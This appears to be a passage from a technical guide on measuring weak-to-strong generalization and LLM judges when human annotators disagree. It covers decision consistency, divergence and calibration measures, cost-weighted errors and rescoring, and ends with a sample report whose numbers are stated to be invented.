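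Guerdan and colleagues tested how much the difference matters on Civil Comments, a collection of online comments rated for toxicity. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o Mini, Mistral Small and Mistral Large as judges. The human raters had to choose one label, and the available data combine "not toxic" with "hard to say". Some raters in that combined category might also have accepted "toxic", but the data don't show what share, so Guerdan and colleagues called it β and tried several values. For each value, they counted a comment as toxic if at least half of the raters would accept that label, and measured how often each judge made the same decision.

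The usual validation picks the judge that most often matches the majority's forced choice, which was Claude 3.5 Sonnet whatever the value of β:

| β | Consistency of Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best judge | Its consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.61 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.61 |
| 0.1 | 0.66 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.66 |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.68 |
| 0.3 | 0.55 | Mistral Small | 0.84 |
| 0.4 | 0.42 | Mistral Small | 1.00 |

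The judge that performed 34% worse is from the β = 0.3 row, where it scored 0.55, about 34% below 0.84. When β was 0.2 or less, the usual validation selected the best of the five judges. Mistral Small would have been a very poor choice at β = 0, where its consistency was only 0.06.

Nobody measured β in people. Guerdan and colleagues argue that 0.3 is plausible because the two judges closest to the human ratings had β values of 0.32 and 0.44. This is weak support, since those values describe how models answer rather than how people do. The experiment shows that the choice of judge can depend on something forced-choice data don't record, but it doesn't show that the usual choice was wrong for these comments. The final version of the study, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025), covers 11 rating tasks and nine models, and reports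 that standard validation picked judges that performed up to 31% worse than those picked by the study's own method.

Even a small β can change what a test measures. Raising β from 0 to 0.05 doubled the share of Civil Comments that counted as toxic at the 50% cutoff.

### Distance from the human split

When the target is the human label distribution, the simplest score is the average squared distance between the student's probability and the annotators' share. For n items, where qᵢ is the student's probability of "insulting" on item i and hᵢ is the share of people who would choose it, the distance is

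D = (1/n) Σ (qᵢ − hᵢ)²

The experimenter estimates hᵢ from a sample of votes, and the sampling error makes D too large. With m votes, it adds an expected hᵢ(1 − hᵢ)/m to each item's squared distance. For a 65/35 split, this is about 0.046 with five votes and 0.011 with 20. The experimenter can remove this excess, on average, by subtracting ĥᵢ(1 − ĥᵢ)/(m − 1) from each item's squared distance, where ĥᵢ is the observed share.

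KL divergence is a common alternative, and *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty* uses it as its main measure. For two classes, the divergence of the student's answer from the human split is

KL(h, q) = h ln(h/q) + (1 − h) ln((1 − h)/(1 − q))

KL divergence depends on the order of h and q. If 30% of people find a comment insulting (h) and the student answers 0.01 (q), KL(h‖q) is 0.78 and KL(q‖h) is 0.31. In the Civil Comments experiment, reversing the order changed the selected judge from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Mistral Small. Guerdan and colleagues recommend Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the same in either order because it averages the KL divergences of h and q from their midpoint.

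If the annotators gave response sets, each answer has its own share. In the example with 100 readers, 80% find "insulting" reasonable and 70% find "not insulting" reasonable. These shares add up to more than 100%, so a student can't match both with one probability. The experimenter has to ask the student about each answer separately.

Response sets also suit a target that accepts any defensible answer. Let A be the set of acceptable answers, for instance those that at least half of the annotators find reasonable, and let S be the set the student lists. Then

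recall = |S ∩ A| / |A|  and  precision = |S ∩ A| / |S|

where the bars count the answers in a set. In the example, A contains both answers. A student that lists only "insulting" has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5. A student that lists both answers on every item would have perfect recall, so the experimenter should run the same test on clear items, where the extra answer lowers precision. The cutoff of one half is a choice as well. At 75%, only "insulting" would be acceptable here.

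### Calibration against annotators

Distances require a good estimate of the split on every item. Calibration needs much less data, because it compares averages over many items. Here the comparison is with annotators instead of gold labels, so when the student is 70% confident, a randomly chosen annotator should agree with it 70% of the time. To measure the error, the experimenter groups the items by confidence and calculates

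ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |agreement_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of items in group b, and the other two terms are the average agreement with annotators and the average confidence in that group.

Researchers usually calculate calibration error against majority labels, which can give the opposite result from calculating it against annotators' individual labels. Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, built a small artificial dataset with two clear clusters and one in which annotators split 70/30. They applied *temperature scaling*, which divides a model's raw scores by a single number, the temperature, chosen to fit a set of labels. Fitting to majority labels gave a temperature of 0.62, which made the model more confident. The calibration error against those labels fell from 3.25% to 1.11%, but the error against annotators rose from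 6.26% to 9.64%.

Fitting the temperature to individual annotations works much better than fitting it to majority labels, and one randomly chosen annotation per item was enough. On photographs with about 51 votes each, this reduced an image classifier's error against annotators to 1.53%, compared with 4.29% for majority labels, and about 250 photographs were enough to bring the error below 2%. On the sentence pairs with 100 votes each, one language model's error was 2.82% instead of 10.55%. A more flexible method that used all the votes cut the error by 55–87% across the whole study. Both ends of that range come from medical images with simulated annotators, and the reduction with real annotators was 71–84%.

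Tao and colleagues also offer a method that estimates disagreement from the model's own confidence, so it needs no individual annotations. It reduced the error by 9% to 77%. The wide range isn't surprising, since a model can have low confidence on an item that people find clear.

The single-annotation result means that ordinary gold labels may be good enough to check calibration in a weak-to-strong experiment, provided each label came from one randomly chosen annotator and not from a vote. But if the experimenter also uses those labels to adjust the student's temperature, the student has received human supervision beyond its weak labels, and the report should disclose that. The adjustment doesn't affect PGR in a two-class task, because changing the temperature never changes which answer the student favors.

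### Flagging decisions and the cost of mistakes

Often a student's probability matters only because someone acts on it. Suppose a moderator flags comments for review, and missing a harmful comment costs five times as much as flagging a harmless one. If p is the probability of harm, leaving the comment alone has an expected cost of 5p and flagging it costs 1 − p. Flagging is cheaper when

5p > 1 − p, so p > 1/6

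Suppose the weak label is 0.3, which is also the right probability. The moderator flags the comment, at an expected loss of 0.7. If the student sharpens 0.3 to 0.01, the moderator doesn't flag the comment, and the expected loss rises to 1.5. Accuracy wouldn't reveal the problem. Sharpening 0.7 to 0.99 changes nothing at this threshold, since the moderator flags the comment either way.

To measure this, the experimenter can count how often the student and the human split lead to the same decision. Guerdan and colleagues call this *decision consistency*, and it is the measure in the Civil Comments table. For a threshold τ, it is the share of items on which qᵢ and hᵢ are both at least τ or both below it. This measure ignores the size of an error. If the human split is 0.17 and τ lies between 0.16 and 0.17, a student that answers 0.16 fails the item, while one that answers 0.99 passes.

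Recalibration only partly solves the problem. At a temperature of 3, an answer of 0.01 becomes about 0.18, just above the threshold. But if the student also gives 0.01 to comments that everyone finds harmless, the moderator will now flag those too.

This reasoning treats 0.3, a share of raters, as a probability of harm. A share of raters isn't always a probability of harm, but it can be if the harm is the reader's own reaction and the raters resemble the people who will see the comment. In that case, if 30% of raters feel insulted, a random reader has about a 30% chance of feeling the same. This fits the approach of Tao and colleagues, who treat the true label as a random draw from the annotators. The moderator still has to assume that the five-to-one weighting applies to every reader.

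The share of raters who call an item harmful isn't the probability of harm when the harm is a separate fact. If three out of ten dermatologists call a skin lesion malignant, the chance of cancer could be 5% or 60%. Someone would have to check how often lesions with that vote turned out to be malignant. A biopsy can often settle the question, so many of these cases are hard rather than ambiguous, although Tao and colleagues describe expert disagreement about such lesions as irreducible uncertainty. The share also isn't a probability of harm when raters disagree about what a rule means. If 30% of them think mocking a politician breaks the rules, the moderator has learned how people read the rules but still needs a ruling on whether it does.

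Costs can also vary between items. Kang and Mussmann (2026), in *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation*, propose counting mistakes on disputed items less than mistakes on items people agree about. They take the cost of an item from its votes:

Δ = ln((yes votes + 1) / (no votes + 1))

The sign of Δ gives the majority label, and its size gives the penalty for a mistake. The penalty is 2.40 for an item with a 10–0 vote, 0.34 for a 6–4 vote, and zero for a 5–5 vote. The *normalized excess cost* is the total penalty for the model's mistakes divided by the total penalty if it got every item wrong.

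On comments from the Civil Comments archive, a simple word-count classifier had an error rate of 5.3% but a normalized excess cost of only 1.8%, so its mistakes were mostly on comments that annotators disagreed about. A fine-tuned language model had a lower error rate, 4.7%, but the same excess cost. Its extra accuracy must have come mainly from comments where a mistake adds little to the excess cost, a possibility worth checking whenever a student's accuracy improves.

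With this score, the experimenter doesn't have to draw a line between clear and ambiguous items, but the score depends on the cost formula. With a cost based on entropy, the first classifier's score was 0.86% instead of 1.76%. An item also counts for more if it has more votes, since a 100–0 vote gives a cost of 4.62. None of the methods Kang and Mussmann tried for using the costs in training consistently did better than ordinary training.

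Kang and Mussmann also warn that calling ambiguous cases "low-cost" could excuse poor performance on items that affect marginalized groups. The earlier comment offends 80% of a small group and 10% of a group four times as large, which is 24% of people overall. This score therefore counts "not offensive" as the right answer, but the moderator would flag the comment at a threshold of 1/6. They recommend reporting who the annotators were and checking whether low agreement is more common on items about particular groups.

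### What the student did to the weak label

Two students can be equally far from the human split for different reasons. One may have copied a poor supervisor, while the other made good weak labels worse. To tell them apart, the experimenter needs the weak supervisor's probabilities on the test items and a tolerance, such as 0.05. If the student's probability differs from the supervisor's by no more than the tolerance, the student has reproduced the label. A larger difference counts as softening the label if the student's answer is closer to 0.5 on the same side, and otherwise as sharpening or overriding it.

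The tolerance is arbitrary, so it is sensible to give the counts for a second value too. Some of the movement may also be chance. Training another student with a different random seed shows how often two students differ by more than the tolerance when nothing else has changed.

The counts alone don't show whether the student did well. An override on an ambiguous item may look like independent judgment or like a preference of the student's own. If the target is the human split, the report should also state how many moves in each category brought the student closer to it. For clear items, it is useful to report how many wrong weak labels and how many right ones the student overrode.

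### Rescoring with other labels

The last step keeps the trained models and changes only the answer key for the ambiguous items. The experimenter calculates PGR on the whole test with the original gold labels, then with the majority of the new votes. For a third version, the experimenter draws one annotator's answer at random for each ambiguous item and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times to get a range of PGR values. If the PGR from the original labels falls outside that range, the original annotators probably shared a convention that some of the models learned.

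*An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty* shows that relabeling can matter even on simple material. On ordinary handwritten digits, new human labels raised accuracy by about three percentage points on the images that annotators disagreed about and made no difference on the others.

Rescoring takes almost no extra work once the votes exist, but it gives the experimenter several PGRs to choose from. The experimenter should therefore choose the main one in advance and record it in the plan.

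### A sample report

All of the numbers in this report are invented. The task is to decide whether each of 1,000 comments is insulting.

| Part of the report | Result |
|---|---|
| Target for ambiguous comments | The share of the site's adult users who would call the comment insulting |
| Fixed before training | Target, groups, main score (PGR on clear comments), tolerance of 0.05, flagging threshold of 1/6 |
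| Groups | 700 clear, 180 ambiguous, 120 unknown; none moved after scoring |
| Annotation | About 350 hours of sorting and review, plus 20 new votes on each ambiguous comment |
| Clear comments | Supervisor 504 right (72%), student 616 (88%), ceiling 658 (94%) |
| **PGR on clear comments** | **0.73 (95% interval 0.63 to 0.82)** |
| Weak labels overridden on clear comments | 126 of 196 wrong ones and 14 of 504 right ones |
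| Unknown comments | Supervisor 78 right (65%), student 96 (80%), ceiling 102 (85%) |
| Ambiguous comments: squared distance from the human split, corrected for 20 votes | Supervisor 0.04, student 0.10 |
| Ambiguous comments: average confidence in the favored answer, and share of annotators who chose it | Supervisor 0.63 and 0.54; student 0.81 and 0.56 |
| Ambiguous comments: same flagging decision as the human split | Supervisor 165 of 180, student 133 of 180 |
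| Ambiguous comments: what the student did | Reproduced 49, sharpened 70, softened 16, overrode 45 |
| Moves that brought the student closer to the human split | 21 of 70 sharpened, 11 of 16 softened, 19 of 45 overridden |
| PGR on the whole test, original gold labels | 0.61 |
| PGR on the whole test, majority of new votes | 0.75 |
| PGR on the whole test, one random annotator per ambiguous comment | 0.74 on average (95% of draws between 0.67 and 0.80) |

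*Interpretation.* The student corrected most of the supervisor's mistakes on clear comments. On ambiguous comments it was much too confident, and most of its changes moved it away from the human split. In 43 of the 47 cases where its flagging decision differed from the human split, it failed to flag the comment, so moderators shouldn't use its probabilities for flagging as they stand. The PGR of 0.61 from the original labels is below the range for random annotators, probably because the original annotators settled many contested comments by a shared convention that the ceiling model learned and the student didn't. Since the target is the views of the site's users, we don't count this against the student.
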